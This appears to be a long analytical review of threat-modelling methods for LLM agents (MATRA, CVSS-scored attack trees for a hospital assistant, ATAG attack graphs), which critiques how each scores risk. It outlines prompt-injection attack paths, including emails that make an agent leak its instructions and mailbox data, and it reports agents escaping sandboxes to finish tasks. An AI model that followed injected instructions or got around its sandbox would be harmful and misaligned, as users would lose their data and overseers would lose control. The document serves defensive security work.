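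The remedy is to limit queries. The database can cut off any query that runs too long and cap simultaneous connections, and a check beforehand can reject queries estimated to need a lot of resources. Van hamme and colleagues find that these limits reduce the risk to 3. That result again depends on the skill rating. A competitor of moderate capability has a high fit for any attack that does not take high skill, so if a heavy query is easy to cause, the paper's own lookup table gives 6.

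The other scenario needs no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition that the bookings be unpaid, so the database cancels every old booking, including paid ones. Customers receive mistaken cancellation notices, the payment program attempts refunds, and the dashboard shows the wrong revenue. Conventional software seldom does this much damage to records unless someone attacks it.

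An accident has no attacker whose capability can be rated, so *MATRA* uses the inherent likelihood of the mistake, which the case study rates as moderate. That rating also caps the result at moderate, which makes sense because a mistake cannot do damage more often than it happens. Without the cap, the lookup table would combine the moderate rating with a high residual likelihood to give high. The agent's freedom to write to the database is rated high. The scenario takes the lower of these two likelihoods, moderate, which with a high impact gives a risk of 6. If the agent's database account can only read, the likelihood of a harmful change falls to low and the risk to 3.

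That calculation uses a high impact because *MATRA* gives each scenario the highest rating from any source. The owner had rated a corrupted database as high impact when an attacker causes it but only moderate when an accident does. With the moderate rating, the accident would score 4 by default and 2 with a read-only account. That rating seems too low, though, since the mass cancellations and mistaken refunds in this story would hurt the business just as much whoever caused them.

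Sandboxing doesn't help in either scenario, because the agent has to reach the database to do its work. The two scenarios also need different database settings, because a read-only account still allows a query that reads too much, and a time limit still allows a quick command that changes the wrong rows.

The read-only account also prevents the agent from changing records, which the developer had asked it to do. The account protects the records only if the agent can't use other credentials, and in this deployment the workspace contains a file of them. Van hamme and colleagues mention an alternative that keeps the feature, in which a person confirms each change before it takes effect. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of such requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Confirmation may work well for a rare operation on thousands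 of bookings, but probably not as a routine check on everything the agent does.

Agents can also do harm unprompted in ways other than hallucination. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and notes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions. The inherent likelihood an analyst sets for one model may therefore be wrong for its successor, and it does not necessarily fall as models improve.

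### Limiting actions against filtering inputs

Van hamme and colleagues conclude that the most effective controls are limits on what the agent can reach and do, and that owners should not rely mainly on filters for malicious input. This conclusion depends on the premise that no available defence brings the likelihood of injection below high. Under their scoring rule, a scenario is only as likely as its least likely objective, so bringing injection down to low would reduce the customer-data scenario's score to 3, just as closing every outbound channel does. It would also help with every attack in the case study, since all of them require the attacker to manipulate the model.

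The evidence for that premise is mixed. OpenClaw's documentation on prompt injection cites success rates above 80% against state-of-the-art defences once attackers adapt to them, but Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. Whether 5% counts as "high" is unclear because the three-level scale has no numerical thresholds. The answer also depends on the deployment, since a customer can make a hundred attempts by email and OpenClaw's users can choose much weaker models than Opus 4.7.

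Besides blocking messages, input-side measures can help a model recognise an attack. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) tested three agents, OpenClaw, Hermes and Claude Code, with five language models. Han recorded the traffic between each agent and its model, which showed whether the model had refused an attack or the agent's software had blocked it. Under the same conditions, models refused markedly more often inside Hermes than inside OpenClaw or Claude Code. Han then varied how the software labels incoming content and found that marking it as untrusted made models markedly better at recognising malicious instructions. The case study rates injection as high in every configuration, so its ratings don't reflect any benefit from such a measure.

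Still, a label changes only what a model tends to do. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) tested whether the models behind OpenClaw would refuse to reach files outside its workspace. They stopped 17% of the attempts on average, although the tests covered only three scenarios. Anthropic had a similar result in an internal red-team exercise, where a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a task with a harmful step in it. The agent sent credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, nothing in them would have looked unusual to a filter. Only limits on the files and network addresses the agent could reach would have prevented this. Input filters wouldn't stop the cancelled bookings either, because the request was legitimate.

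Hard limits also fail, usually where the agent needs the access to do its work. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, could contact only approved addresses, which had to include Anthropic's own service. Someone showed that injected instructions could make it upload a user's files to an attacker's account on that service, even though the sandbox worked as designed. Anthropic concluded that approving an address means approving everything that anyone can do there, and it fixed the flaw by checking whose account each request used. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* likewise notes that a sandboxed OpenClaw agent can still misuse anything within its permitted scope.

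The conclusion is therefore strongest for abilities the agent doesn't need. If the developer only wants reports from the database, a read-only account prevents the damage, whether from an attacker or a mistake, however often injections succeed. If the agent needs the ability for its job, such as replying to customers, the developer can restrict it but not remove it, so the chance that an injection succeeds matters again.

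Developers who run such agents use both kinds of defence. OpenClaw calls the choice of model the "first and cheapest layer" and advises hard enforcement for any damage the owner would not accept. OpenAI runs persistent agents of this kind with sandboxing, separate identities and automatic review of their actions.

### Gaps in the tree

All of these scores start from expert judgement. Van hamme and colleagues kept the scales coarse and attached a rating to every node so that others could check them, and they suggest that results from red-team benchmarks or records of real operation could replace some of the guesses. Coarse scales make experts more likely to agree, but each disagreement changes the score more. In the customer-data scenario, a one-step difference on the skill scale changes the risk from 3 to 6, which might well decide whether an owner spends money on reducing it.

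These trees, like any attack tree, also omit whatever the analyst and the catalogues missed. The layered structure makes gaps easier to fix, since an analyst who learns of a new outbound channel can add it under "get the data out" and see at once which scenarios it affects. Software may help find gaps earlier. *ThreatForest* (2026), for example, uses language models to generate attack trees and match them to catalogued techniques. *MATRA* does not cover threats specific to privacy. It includes the theft of personal data but not, for instance, what a business might do with data it legitimately holds.

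The case study also uses OpenClaw as a single agent. Van hamme and colleagues expect that a system of several agents may need additions to the method, because a compromise can spread when one agent's output becomes another's input. Anthropic describes how, if an agent trusts another agent's reports more than it trusts web pages, injected instructions from a web page gain authority when the other agent passes them on.

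## Attack-defence trees for a hospital assistant, scored with CVSS

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, take most of their scores from public records of software flaws, in which security specialists have already rated how hard each flaw is to exploit. A *MATRA* score instead depends on an analyst's judgement of the attacker's skill and the strength of the defences. Nagaraja and Bahsi apply their method to a language-model assistant connected to patients' health records, and use it to compare sets of defences by effectiveness and cost.

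### The assistant and its attackers

The assistant is a hypothetical but typical system. Patients and clinicians type questions into a web application. An orchestrator, which acts as an AI agent, plans the work, fetches health records and calls outside services such as translators and medical knowledge bases. The language model then writes an answer from what the orchestrator gives it. The orchestrator also stores intermediate results and earlier parts of the conversation for later steps.

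Nagaraja and Bahsi had already applied the STRIDE checklist to this design in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*. They found three families of threats. Conventional threats, such as stolen passwords, target the ordinary computing parts. Adversarial machine-learning threats target the model, for instance by poisoning its training data. Conversational threats, such as prompt injection, manipulate the model through the text it receives.

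One attack path can combine these families. An attacker might have to break into a server to learn a model's parameters before preparing an input that fools it. To capture such combinations, the newer study builds a tree for each of three goals:

- **Altering medical guidance.** The attacker wants the assistant to give a wrong diagnosis or recommend an unsafe drug. The tree has five branches: prompt injection, badly managed sessions, manipulation of the orchestrator, tampering with the model, and interception of web traffic.
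- **Leaking health records.** The attacker might take over a user's session, read data that the system has cached from another patient's conversation, or get the model to reveal records it memorised in training.
- **Blocking access.** The attacker might flood the assistant with requests, trap its agents in an endless loop, or disable an outside service that it needs.

### Preconditions, execution and impact

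Nagaraja and Bahsi split every attack path into three parts. The preconditions are what must already have gone wrong, the execution is the attack itself, and the impact is the harm at the root. In the tree for altering medical guidance, the prompt-injection branch looks like this in outline:

- Prompt injection (SAND)
  - Gain control of what reaches the model (OR)
    - Take over a user's computer
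    - Hijack a user's account
    - Misuse an authorised account
    - Intercept the web session
    - Steal an API key, a credential that programs use
  - Inject instructions (OR)
    - Directly
    - Indirectly, through a translator, knowledge base or tool

The split shows that stronger logins make the model harder to reach, while prompt filters make injection harder for someone who has already reached it. Defences in these trees make a step more difficult but do not remove it.

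### The exploitability formula

A CVSS base score adds a number for how easy a flaw is to exploit to a number for how much harm it does. Nagaraja and Bahsi use only the first number for the steps below the root. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives it as:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

| Factor | What it describes | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close the attacker must be | Anywhere on the network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local access 0.55, physical contact 0.2 |
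| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on special conditions, such as exact timing | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, ordinary user 0.62, administrator 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether another person must do something, such as click a link | None 0.85, required 0.62 |

A higher E means an easier attack. The maximum is 3.89, for an attack that anyone on the internet can carry out with no account, no special conditions and no help from a victim.

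To score a step, the analyst finds a known flaw that resembles it and copies the flaw's four ratings. If several flaws fit, the analyst uses the easiest to exploit. When an attack on a language model has no close match, the analyst adapts the ratings of a similar flaw and records the reasons.

As in *MATRA*, an OR node takes the highest score among its children, and AND and SAND nodes take the lowest.

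The preconditions can also make the execution step easier or harder. Some give the attacker a stable foothold, while others depend on rare timing and make the next step more difficult. Nagaraja and Bahsi represent this with a majority rule. The execution step gets low complexity if more of the preconditions have low complexity than high, and high complexity otherwise, including in a tie. The other three factors still come from the flaw that represents the execution step, since carrying them over from the preconditions would count the same obstacle twice.

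The harm enters once, at the root. A hijacked session can lead to altered guidance or to leaked records, and hijacking it is equally hard in both cases. Adding harm at every step would count it repeatedly and would stop analysts from reusing that part of the tree. The last two formulas are:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Score = Impact + E, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

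C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Altered guidance is a loss of integrity, leaked records a loss of confidentiality, and blocked access a loss of availability. Each goal's loss is rated high, 0.56, and its other two losses are zero, so the impact is 3.60 for all three goals.

### Scoring the prompt-injection path

The attacker can meet any of the five preconditions over the network, and they differ in the other factors:

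| Precondition | Complexity | Privileges | User interaction | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take over a user's computer | Low | None | None | 3.89 |
| Hijack a user's account | Low | Ordinary user | None | 2.84 |
| Misuse an authorised account | Low | Ordinary user | None | 2.84 |
| Intercept the web session | High | None | None | 2.22 |
| Steal an API key | Low | Ordinary user | Required | 2.07 |

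The preconditions form an OR node, so together they score 3.89. Four of the five have low complexity, so the injection step gets low complexity too, and direct and indirect injection both score 3.89. The path takes the lower score of the two stages, which is also 3.89. Adding the impact of 3.60 gives a final score of 7.5, which CVSS classes as high.

This example also shows a flaw in the majority rule, which counts every precondition even though the attacker needs only one. Suppose an analyst adds three more ways to reach the model, all with high complexity. Low and high are now tied at four each, so the injection step becomes high-complexity and falls to 2.22. The final score drops from 7.5 to 5.9, even though the attacker has more options than before. Nagaraja and Bahsi call it conservative to resolve ties as high complexity, but high complexity lowers the score, so a cautious defender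 would resolve them as low. The published comparisons of defences would be the same without the rule.

### Defences and their costs

Nagaraja and Bahsi model each defence as a change to one or more of the four factors. With multi-factor login, for example, hijacking an account requires administrator privileges instead of ordinary user privileges, which lowers that step's score from 2.84 to 1.23.

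They also give each defence a cost level from 1 to 4, based on the engineering work, new infrastructure, continuing operations and inconvenience to users. One engineer can make a level 1 change without users noticing. A level 3 change takes several teams and causes noticeable friction, and level 4 means a programme across the whole organisation. The results for prompt injection are:

| Defences | Preconditions | Execution | Path | Final score | Cost levels |
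|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| One precondition hardened | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| All preconditions hardened | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Guardrails on prompts only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| All preconditions hardened, plus human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Hardening one precondition helps little because the attacker can use another. The hospital in this case ties sessions to known devices, which makes it harder to profit from a hijacked computer, so the attacker turns to a hijacked or misused account at 2.84. Adding the other controls one by one shows how slowly the path score falls:

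| Control added | Easiest remaining precondition | Path score |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions tied to known devices | Hijack or misuse an account | 2.84 |
| Multi-factor login | Misuse an account | 2.84 |
| Tighter limits on each account | Intercept the web session | 2.22 |
| Stricter checks on encrypted connections | Steal an API key | 2.07 |
| Narrower permissions for each API key | Take over a computer or intercept the session | 1.62 |

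Guardrails on prompts alone lower the score to 2.22, the same as the first three controls combined, which have cost levels of 3, 3 and 2. The guardrails include converting input to a standard form, at cost level 2, and marking off instructions from data, at level 1. CVSS rates attack complexity as either low or high, so the first guardrail that makes it high gives the full reduction and any others add nothing. If marking off instructions is enough, it is easily the cheapest improvement available. But the CVSS weights set the size of the reduction, and they cut the score by 43% whether the guardrail is excellent or barely works.

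Human approval does not lower the path score any further once the hospital has hardened every precondition. It lowers the execution step from 2.22 to 1.62, but the path score is the lower of the execution and precondition scores, and the preconditions have already brought it down to 1.62. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this result useful because it can help a hospital avoid paying twice for the same reduction. They still recommend approval as a last resort for high-impact actions, and put its cost at level 4 because it needs staff.

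They did not report a score for human approval combined with guardrails alone, but their figures give 1.62 for that as well. The hospital could therefore reach the same score by protecting the execution step and leaving the preconditions as they were. In their analysis of the orchestrator, restricting which tasks it may run, enforcing the order of those tasks and verifying what passes between its parts also gives 1.62, the same score as hardening all of its preconditions. The first set of controls has cost levels of 2–4 and the second 3–4.

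Nagaraja and Bahsi wanted to find the greatest reduction in exploitability per unit of cost, but these cost levels are ranks, so they can't be added up or divided by. A range such as 2–3 gives the levels of the individual controls in a set, not their total cost. Hardening every precondition therefore looks no more expensive than tying sessions to known devices, although it includes that control and five others. A hospital would need its own estimates of money and staff time before choosing.

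### When one defence fails

The finding about human approval holds only while the other defences work. If the hospital has hardened every precondition and the device check then fails, the score for taking over a user's computer returns to 3.89. Most of the preconditions are low-complexity again, so the injection step also returns to 3.89, and the path is as easy as it was with no defences. Human approval would cap the path's score at 2.84. Approval is therefore useful as a second layer, and rerunning the calculation with each defence removed in turn would show this.

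The score for approval is doubtful. Nagaraja and Bahsi model approval as required user interaction, the CVSS factor for cases where, for example, a victim has to click a link. Clicking the link helps the attack, whereas a clinician's review of a treatment is meant to stop it. The factor lowers the score by 27% in both cases, however carefully the clinician reads. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of requests, which suggests that how carefully people review could vary a great deal.

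Nagaraja and Bahsi leave detection measures such as alerts, logs and audits out of E because they can limit the damage but usually don't make a single successful attack harder. That is consistent with CVSS, but it omits a lot when an attack on a language model may take many tries. An alert after the third attempt could prevent the next forty. It is also hard to separate measures that make an attack harder from those that don't. Short-lived session tokens lower the score because they give an attacker less time, but frequently replacing API keys doesn't lower it, even though it has much the same effect.

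### What a borrowed score measures

Using the CVSS scores of known flaws lets a team compare designs before it has built anything to test. MulVAL-style attack graphs need facts about installed software and network settings, which don't exist at that stage. Nagaraja and Bahsi ran no attacks, so the results depend on how well each known flaw represents its attack step.

The most influential match between an attack step and known flaws is a poor one. Taking over a user's computer is the only precondition that scores 3.89. The tree describes this step as malware on a user's device, but the three flaws behind the score are in server and network products, including Microsoft SharePoint, and an attacker can exploit them remotely without anyone's help. FIRST, the non-profit that maintains CVSS, advises a local attack vector for malicious content that a user must download or receive, in its *Common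 Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide*. With that rating and required user interaction, the step would score 1.83. The path would then start at 2.84 and have a final score of 6.5, which tying sessions to known devices would not lower.

The tree's structure affects the results even more. It requires an attacker to control what reaches the model before any injection, direct or indirect. But someone who can edit a web page or knowledge base that the assistant reads doesn't need a user's computer or account. If indirect injection were a separate path with the same execution score, hardening all five preconditions would leave the branch at 3.89 and guardrails would lower it to 2.22, reversing the ranking of the two strategies.

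A CVSS score also applies only if the flaw exists. It rates how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw, but does not measure how likely this hospital's system is to have it. The path for extracting health records from the model, for example, scores 7.5 only if the model has memorised some. FIRST warns that CVSS measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk.

FIRST also designed CVSS to rate flaws individually and offers only informal guidance on chains of them. The formula has some support for single flaws. NIST's draft report *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation* compared the formula's scores with the judgement of the experts who maintain CVSS and found an average gap of 0.13 points and a maximum of 0.40. No comparable check exists for the rules that Nagaraja and Bahsi use to combine scores along a path.

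### The same hospital with expert ratings

An earlier study of the same assistant produced a different ranking. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, which they first presented at a workshop in December 2025, rated likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied them. Each likelihood came from the most feasible attack path, judged by the technical skill and the knowledge of the hospital's procedures that it required. They published results for the goal of altering medical guidance:

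| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's information affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

These ratings distinguish a possibly fatal misdiagnosis from a mix-up that staff can usually correct. In the CVSS version, both would have an impact score of 3.60, as would an outage.

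The two studies also differ on which attacks are easy. The earlier one rated the likelihood of intercepting web traffic at 3, and that of manipulating the orchestrator and tampering with the model at 2–3 each. With CVSS, interception is the hardest of the five branches at 2.22, while orchestrator manipulation and model tampering both score the maximum of 3.89.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two scales count different things. To manipulate the orchestrator usefully, an attacker may have to know how the hospital orders tests, analyses them and prescribes drugs. The earlier study lowered the likelihood for that reason, but FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker already knows the target's weaknesses in detail. That assumption makes sense for a software flaw, because one expert can publish a method for everyone else to use. Knowledge of one hospital's procedures doesn't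 spread as easily, so the earlier ratings are probably more accurate for an outsider. But those ratings were also judgements, and Nagaraja and Bahsi left it to future work to have medical and security experts validate them.

### Whether CVSS can tell attacks apart

Some researchers doubt that CVSS suits attacks on language models. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) collected 56 attacks, eight from each of seven classes such as jailbreaks, prompt injection and poisoning. Three language models rated every attack with CVSS and three other scoring systems, and the researchers combined the ratings and checked the reasoning behind them.

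The CVSS ratings were very similar. The attack vector was "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks, and most attacks required no privileges and no user interaction. The type of harm differed between classes of attack but hardly varied within each class. Only attack complexity varied much among similar attacks. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that CVSS and the other three systems are inadequate for ranking such attacks.

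Their final scores varied more than that conclusion suggests. The eight poisoning attacks ranged from 5.3 to 9.3, but all sixteen attacks that extract data or work out what a model was trained on scored either 6.8 or 8.6, depending only on complexity. Similar ratings can also be correct, since people do attack online models over the network. To show that CVSS ranks the attacks wrongly, the researchers would have needed a separate measure of how dangerous each attack is. They suggest that future scoring systems include success rates.

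Nagaraja and Bahsi reply that the problem comes from scoring attacks in isolation, and that joining them into paths lets CVSS distinguish them. Their results don't support this, since 13 of the 15 branches in their three trees score exactly 7.5. The other two are interception of web traffic, at 5.9, and flooding with prompts, at 6.5. FIRST also gives 7.5 to a flaw that makes a web server reveal its administrator's password to anyone who sends it a simple request.

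The method makes such ties likely. With a maximum exploitability of 3.89 and an impact fixed at 3.60, no path can score above 7.5. An OR node takes the score of its highest-scoring child, so one very easy precondition can raise the whole set to the maximum, and a larger tree is more likely to contain one. Nagaraja and Bahsi also fix the type of harm within each goal, and they fix the CVSS setting for whether an attack spreads beyond the flawed component. Both helped distinguish classes of attack in Mansour Bahar and Wazan's data.

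Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge the clustering and attribute it to their deliberate choice to study systems that attackers can reach over the internet, assume no defences at the start and pick serious outcomes. They warn against treating equal scores as equal risks, because the trees show different weaknesses behind them. For instance, prompt injection depends mostly on users' devices and weak guardrails, while attacks on the orchestrator depend on unchecked tasks and shared memory. These differences help an engineer decide where to work, but the trees would show them without any CVSS scores.

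The scores spread out once defences are included, ranging from 3.89 down to 1.62, and Nagaraja and Bahsi consider these changes more important than the starting values. However, the changes follow from their assumptions about which factor each defence alters, so they indicate which controls to test first but not how well those controls work.

Nagaraja and Bahsi propose rescoring the trees with CVSS 4.0, which has finer categories. Version 3.1 cannot represent a prompt that runs up enormous computing costs or agents that keep calling one another, so they had to approximate these attacks with the four factors. Finer categories may well break some of the ties but would still not measure how often a particular model follows an injected instruction.

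## Attack graphs generated by software for two multi-agent applications

ATAG, a tool built by Gandhi and colleagues, scores attacks on applications in which several AI agents pass work to one another. It bases the scores on success rates from published studies of attacks on particular language models. In ATAG, software assembles the attack paths, whereas analysts drew the trees in *MATRA* and the hospital study by hand.

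The first version, from June 2025, covers two applications, a trip planner and an email responder. Gandhi and colleagues presented a later version on 3 June 2026, according to AsiaCCS's *Full Program* (2026). That version's abstract mentions three applications but otherwise describes the same findings.

### From an application to a graph

ATAG has four modules. One of them, the agent modeller, describes the application as a set of facts about which agent receives the user's request, which one produces the final output, which agents pass data to each other, and which can reach outside services such as websites or a mail server.

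The vulnerability mapper looks up the language model behind each agent in a database of known attacks and writes a fact for each relevant record. Other facts list the protections an agent lacks, such as a check on incoming text. The graph generator then runs MulVAL on these facts, with new rules for attacks on agents. The analyser lists the paths through the resulting graph and ranks them by risk.

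The new rules treat agents much as MulVAL's original rules treated machines, so an attacker who influences one agent can then reach the agents that receive its output. Those agents read the output as part of their normal work, so the attacker doesn't have to break into them.

### A database of 44 attacks

Each record in the database describes one attack on one model version. The database's public page, *LLM Vulnerability Database Schema*, lists the fields, which include the type of weakness, the attacker's technique in the MITRE ATLAS catalogue, the tools the model had, and whether the attack harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. A record also has a CVSS severity, a source and, if the source reported one, an attack success rate. In one record, an attacker plants a malicious document in the collection that a version of Llama 3 searches before it answers. The attack succeeded 64%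 of the time, and its severity is 4.0, or medium.

In 2025 the database had 44 records on 37 model versions. The records came from three papers and from attacks that Gandhi and colleagues ran. The researchers added these attacks because most published ones target a model on its own, while agents with web access appear to be more vulnerable.

That is very few records for so many models. The two case studies use seven attacks on GPT-4o mini, the model behind every agent in both applications. If the database has a record for each of the seven, the other 37 records cover 36 model versions, or about one each. A company whose agents ran on one of those models would get a graph with few or no attack paths, simply because the database had so few records of attacks on it. Promptfoo's *Language Model Security Database* is much larger. Promptfoo counted 985 findings on 1,119 models in it in September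 2026.

More records would not be enough, though, because ATAG's published rules are written for particular attacks. The rule for the trip planner's first step applies only if the agent's model has a record for "malicious link injection". A record of a different jailbreak on the same model has no effect until someone writes a rule for it. MulVAL's original rules avoided this problem by describing general kinds of attack.

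### How the trip planner produces a misleading itinerary

The trip planner has three agents that work in sequence. A city-selection agent works out the destination, dates and interests from the user's request. A research agent searches online for hotels, restaurants and sights, and an itinerary agent turns the research into a plan. In the attack that Gandhi and colleagues staged, the traveller receives an itinerary with a stop at a dangerous place that the attacker chose.

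The attacker first inserts an instruction into the travel request, directing the application to a particular website. The graph includes this step because the city-selection agent accepts outside input without any check and runs on a model with a recorded weakness to malicious links.

The research agent then visits the website, where hidden text recommends the attacker's location. Gandhi and colleagues class this as excessive agency, meaning the agent goes beyond its intended function. The step's preconditions are that the injection worked, the city-selection agent passes its output to the research agent, the research agent can reach the internet, and its model has a recorded weakness to malicious outside content.

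The itinerary agent puts the location into the plan. The attack requires a compromised research agent that passes on its findings, a model with a recorded weakness to malicious retrieved content, and an itinerary agent whose output goes to the user.

The graph has only 18 nodes: 12 facts, three rules and three results. Making any one of the 12 facts false breaks the path. The missing check on the travel request is probably the easiest to change, and adding that check removes the path from the graph.

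The real trip planner would still be at risk. ATAG treats a check as either present or missing, but a real check lets some malicious requests through. The research agent also reads public websites, where an indirect prompt injection could reach it whatever the request contains. ATAG's rule doesn't cover this route because it requires the attacker to have compromised the previous agent. The graph also leaves out how the attacker gets text into someone else's travel request. It assumes that an attacker can reach any agent that takes user input.

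### How the email responder leaks a mailbox

The email responder answers a user's high-priority messages. An orchestrator takes the user's request and directs four other agents: a fetcher that retrieves mail, a categoriser, a prioritiser, and a drafter that writes and sends replies. The attacker is an outsider who can only send email to the user.

In the first stage of the attack, an email gets the categoriser to reveal its instructions, and the drafter sends them back in a reply. The attacker learns from them how the application works. In the second stage, another email gets the drafter to search the mailbox for sensitive messages and include extracts in its reply. The drafter already has permission to search the mailbox and send mail, so the attacker needs no further access.

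ATAG's graph breaks this into six results:

| Result | Earlier results it needs |
|---|---|
| The orchestrator accepts injected instructions | None |
| The fetcher retrieves a malicious email | Injected orchestrator |
| The categoriser gives in to pressure in the email | Malicious email |
| The categoriser misclassifies the email | Malicious email |
| The drafter reveals internal instructions | Injected orchestrator, pressured categoriser |
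| The drafter leaks data from the mailbox | Injected orchestrator, misclassified email, revealed instructions |

According to Gandhi and colleagues, each compromise leads to the next when agents work in sequence, whereas an orchestrator with several agents under it can give an attacker multiple routes and worthwhile goals. In this case, the goals are the internal instructions and the mailbox's contents.

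### Multiplying along a path

ATAG scores agents and paths separately. To score an agent's risk, it multiplies the agent's number of connections to other agents, a proxy for impact, by the published success rates of attacks on the agent's model. Every agent in the trip planner runs on the same model, so their scores differ only because of their connections. The research agent has two connections and the others have one each, so its risk score is twice theirs. The number of connections may indicate how far a compromise could spread, but not what the agent itself could do. An agent that pays invoices and talks to one other agent would score lower than an agent that passes summaries between two.

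For paths, ATAG multiplies success rates from one step to the next:

Result's score = rule's own score × product of the scores of everything the rule needs

The product includes the scores of recorded weaknesses and earlier results. A recorded weakness's score is its published success rate. Each rule also has its own fixed score. If several rules lead to the same result, ATAG uses the highest score, as *MATRA* does.

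Suppose every attack works 80% of the time and every rule scores 1. The trip-planner path scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. The email attack has six steps, and multiplying once for each gives 0.26, but ATAG's formula gives 0.11 because it counts some steps repeatedly. The mailbox leak depends on the injected orchestrator both directly and through the misclassified email and the revealed instructions. The formula counts that one injection four times. This is the same kind of error as counting the intruder's badge twice because it opens both the turnstile and the office door.

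The formula also scores results rather than routes, so every path to the same final result gets the same score. ATAG's path-listing procedure finds four paths from the injected orchestrator to the mailbox leak but cannot rank them. The shortest goes straight from the injection to the leak. None of the four is a complete attack, because under ATAG's rules the leak depends on all five earlier results, and each path omits at least one.

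ATAG calls a path's score its risk, but the score measures only likelihood. The database has a severity rating for each attack, but neither the rules nor the path formula uses it. A path that ends in a slightly wrong itinerary could therefore score higher than one that ends in a leaked mailbox.

Gandhi and colleagues do not discuss scores for either application. The database could not have supplied a score for the whole email attack, because the record of GPT-4o mini revealing its instructions has no success rate. Even where every step has a rate, the rates may come from studies that measured success differently.

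### Whether the graph found anything new

Gandhi and colleagues staged both attacks, wrote one set of rules for the misleading itinerary and another for the mailbox leak, and gave ATAG facts that met the conditions of those rules. They conclude that the tool is validated because it captured every weakness and attack path they had demonstrated, but with those rules and facts it could hardly have missed any. Neither graph contains an attack that they had not already carried out.

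Some rules also turn details of the staged attack into requirements. In the graph, the drafter must reveal internal instructions before it can leak mailbox data. Those instructions helped the attacker prepare the second email, but an attacker who already knew how the application worked would not need them. If the developers stopped the instructions from leaking, ATAG would no longer show a path to the mailbox, even though the drafter could still send mailbox data to a stranger.

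Each application's list of weaknesses also contains exactly those its attack requires. Both applications run on GPT-4o mini, so looking up the model should give both the same seven weaknesses, but the published lists have three for the trip planner and the other four for the email responder. A more informative test would give both applications all seven weaknesses and both sets of rules, or have one team write the rules and another stage the attacks.

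*LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of the field, credits ATAG with automating the discovery of multi-step attack paths. The software joins the steps, but people have to write the rules that determine which steps can join. Gandhi and colleagues themselves call the tool semi-automated.

People also have to write the facts and rules consistently. MulVAL matches names exactly, so a spelling mistake can remove a path from the graph without warning. The 2025 paper prints the research agent's name in two forms, probably to save space. Anyone who ran those facts as printed would see the trip-planner attack stop after its first step.

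### How fast the database ages

On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it plans to shut down GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027, about 19 months after the first version of ATAG appeared. It recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. *LLM Vulnerability Database Schema* still listed the same three source papers in March 2026, all from 2023 or 2024.

If the trip planner's developers switched to GPT-6 Luna, the vulnerability mapper would find nothing unless someone had already tested that model and added the results. Every step in the trip planner's path requires a recorded weakness, so the path would disappear from the graph even if the new model were just as vulnerable. The developers would have to repeat the attacks on the new model before they could treat an empty graph as evidence of safety.

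Retesting is easier than starting again, because the links between agents, the tools they can use and most of the missing checks don't depend on the model. A team could keep that part of the graph and treat every model as vulnerable until tests showed how often attacks on it succeed. This would produce more false alarms, but missing data would no longer make an application look safe.

### Speed and accuracy

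ATAG's main advantage over a hand-drawn tree is that a team can easily run it again. If the developers add an agent or remove the drafter's permission to send mail, they change a few facts and generate a new graph. Anyone who uses the same facts and rules gets the same result, whereas analysts drawing trees by hand may well disagree about the same application. The graph also shows the facts behind each step, so a reviewer can challenge them individually.

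An analyst could have drawn the trip planner's single path by hand in a few minutes. The time ATAG saves would matter more for an application with dozens of agents, but Gandhi and colleagues left the question of how well it handles larger applications to future work.

Stevanovic and Wachter (2026), in *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting*, measured the speed and accuracy of a similar approach, though for ordinary web applications rather than AI agents. They used language models to draft new MulVAL rules, manually checked the rules relevant to web attacks, and converted the output of three security scanners into facts. They then ran the system on 54 web-hacking exercises. They had used each exercise's source code and published solutions to determine which flaws it required, which gave them an answer key independent of their rules that ATAG's case studies lacked.

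The system was fast. It took a median of 24.9 seconds per exercise, and MulVAL's reasoning took a median of only 2.7 seconds. It was much less accurate:

| Result | Exercises |
|---|---|
| At least one path to the attacker's goal | 54 of 54 |
| Paths included every required kind of flaw | 28 of 54 |
| Paths included some of the required kinds | 2 of 54 |
| Paths included none of the required kinds | 24 of 54 |

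On average, 83.9% of the paths in a graph were unrelated to the intended solution. Some may describe other real flaws, and Stevanovic and Wachter warn that restricting the rules to known answers could hide alternative attacks. But someone would have to sort through the irrelevant paths, which takes up some of the time the software saves.

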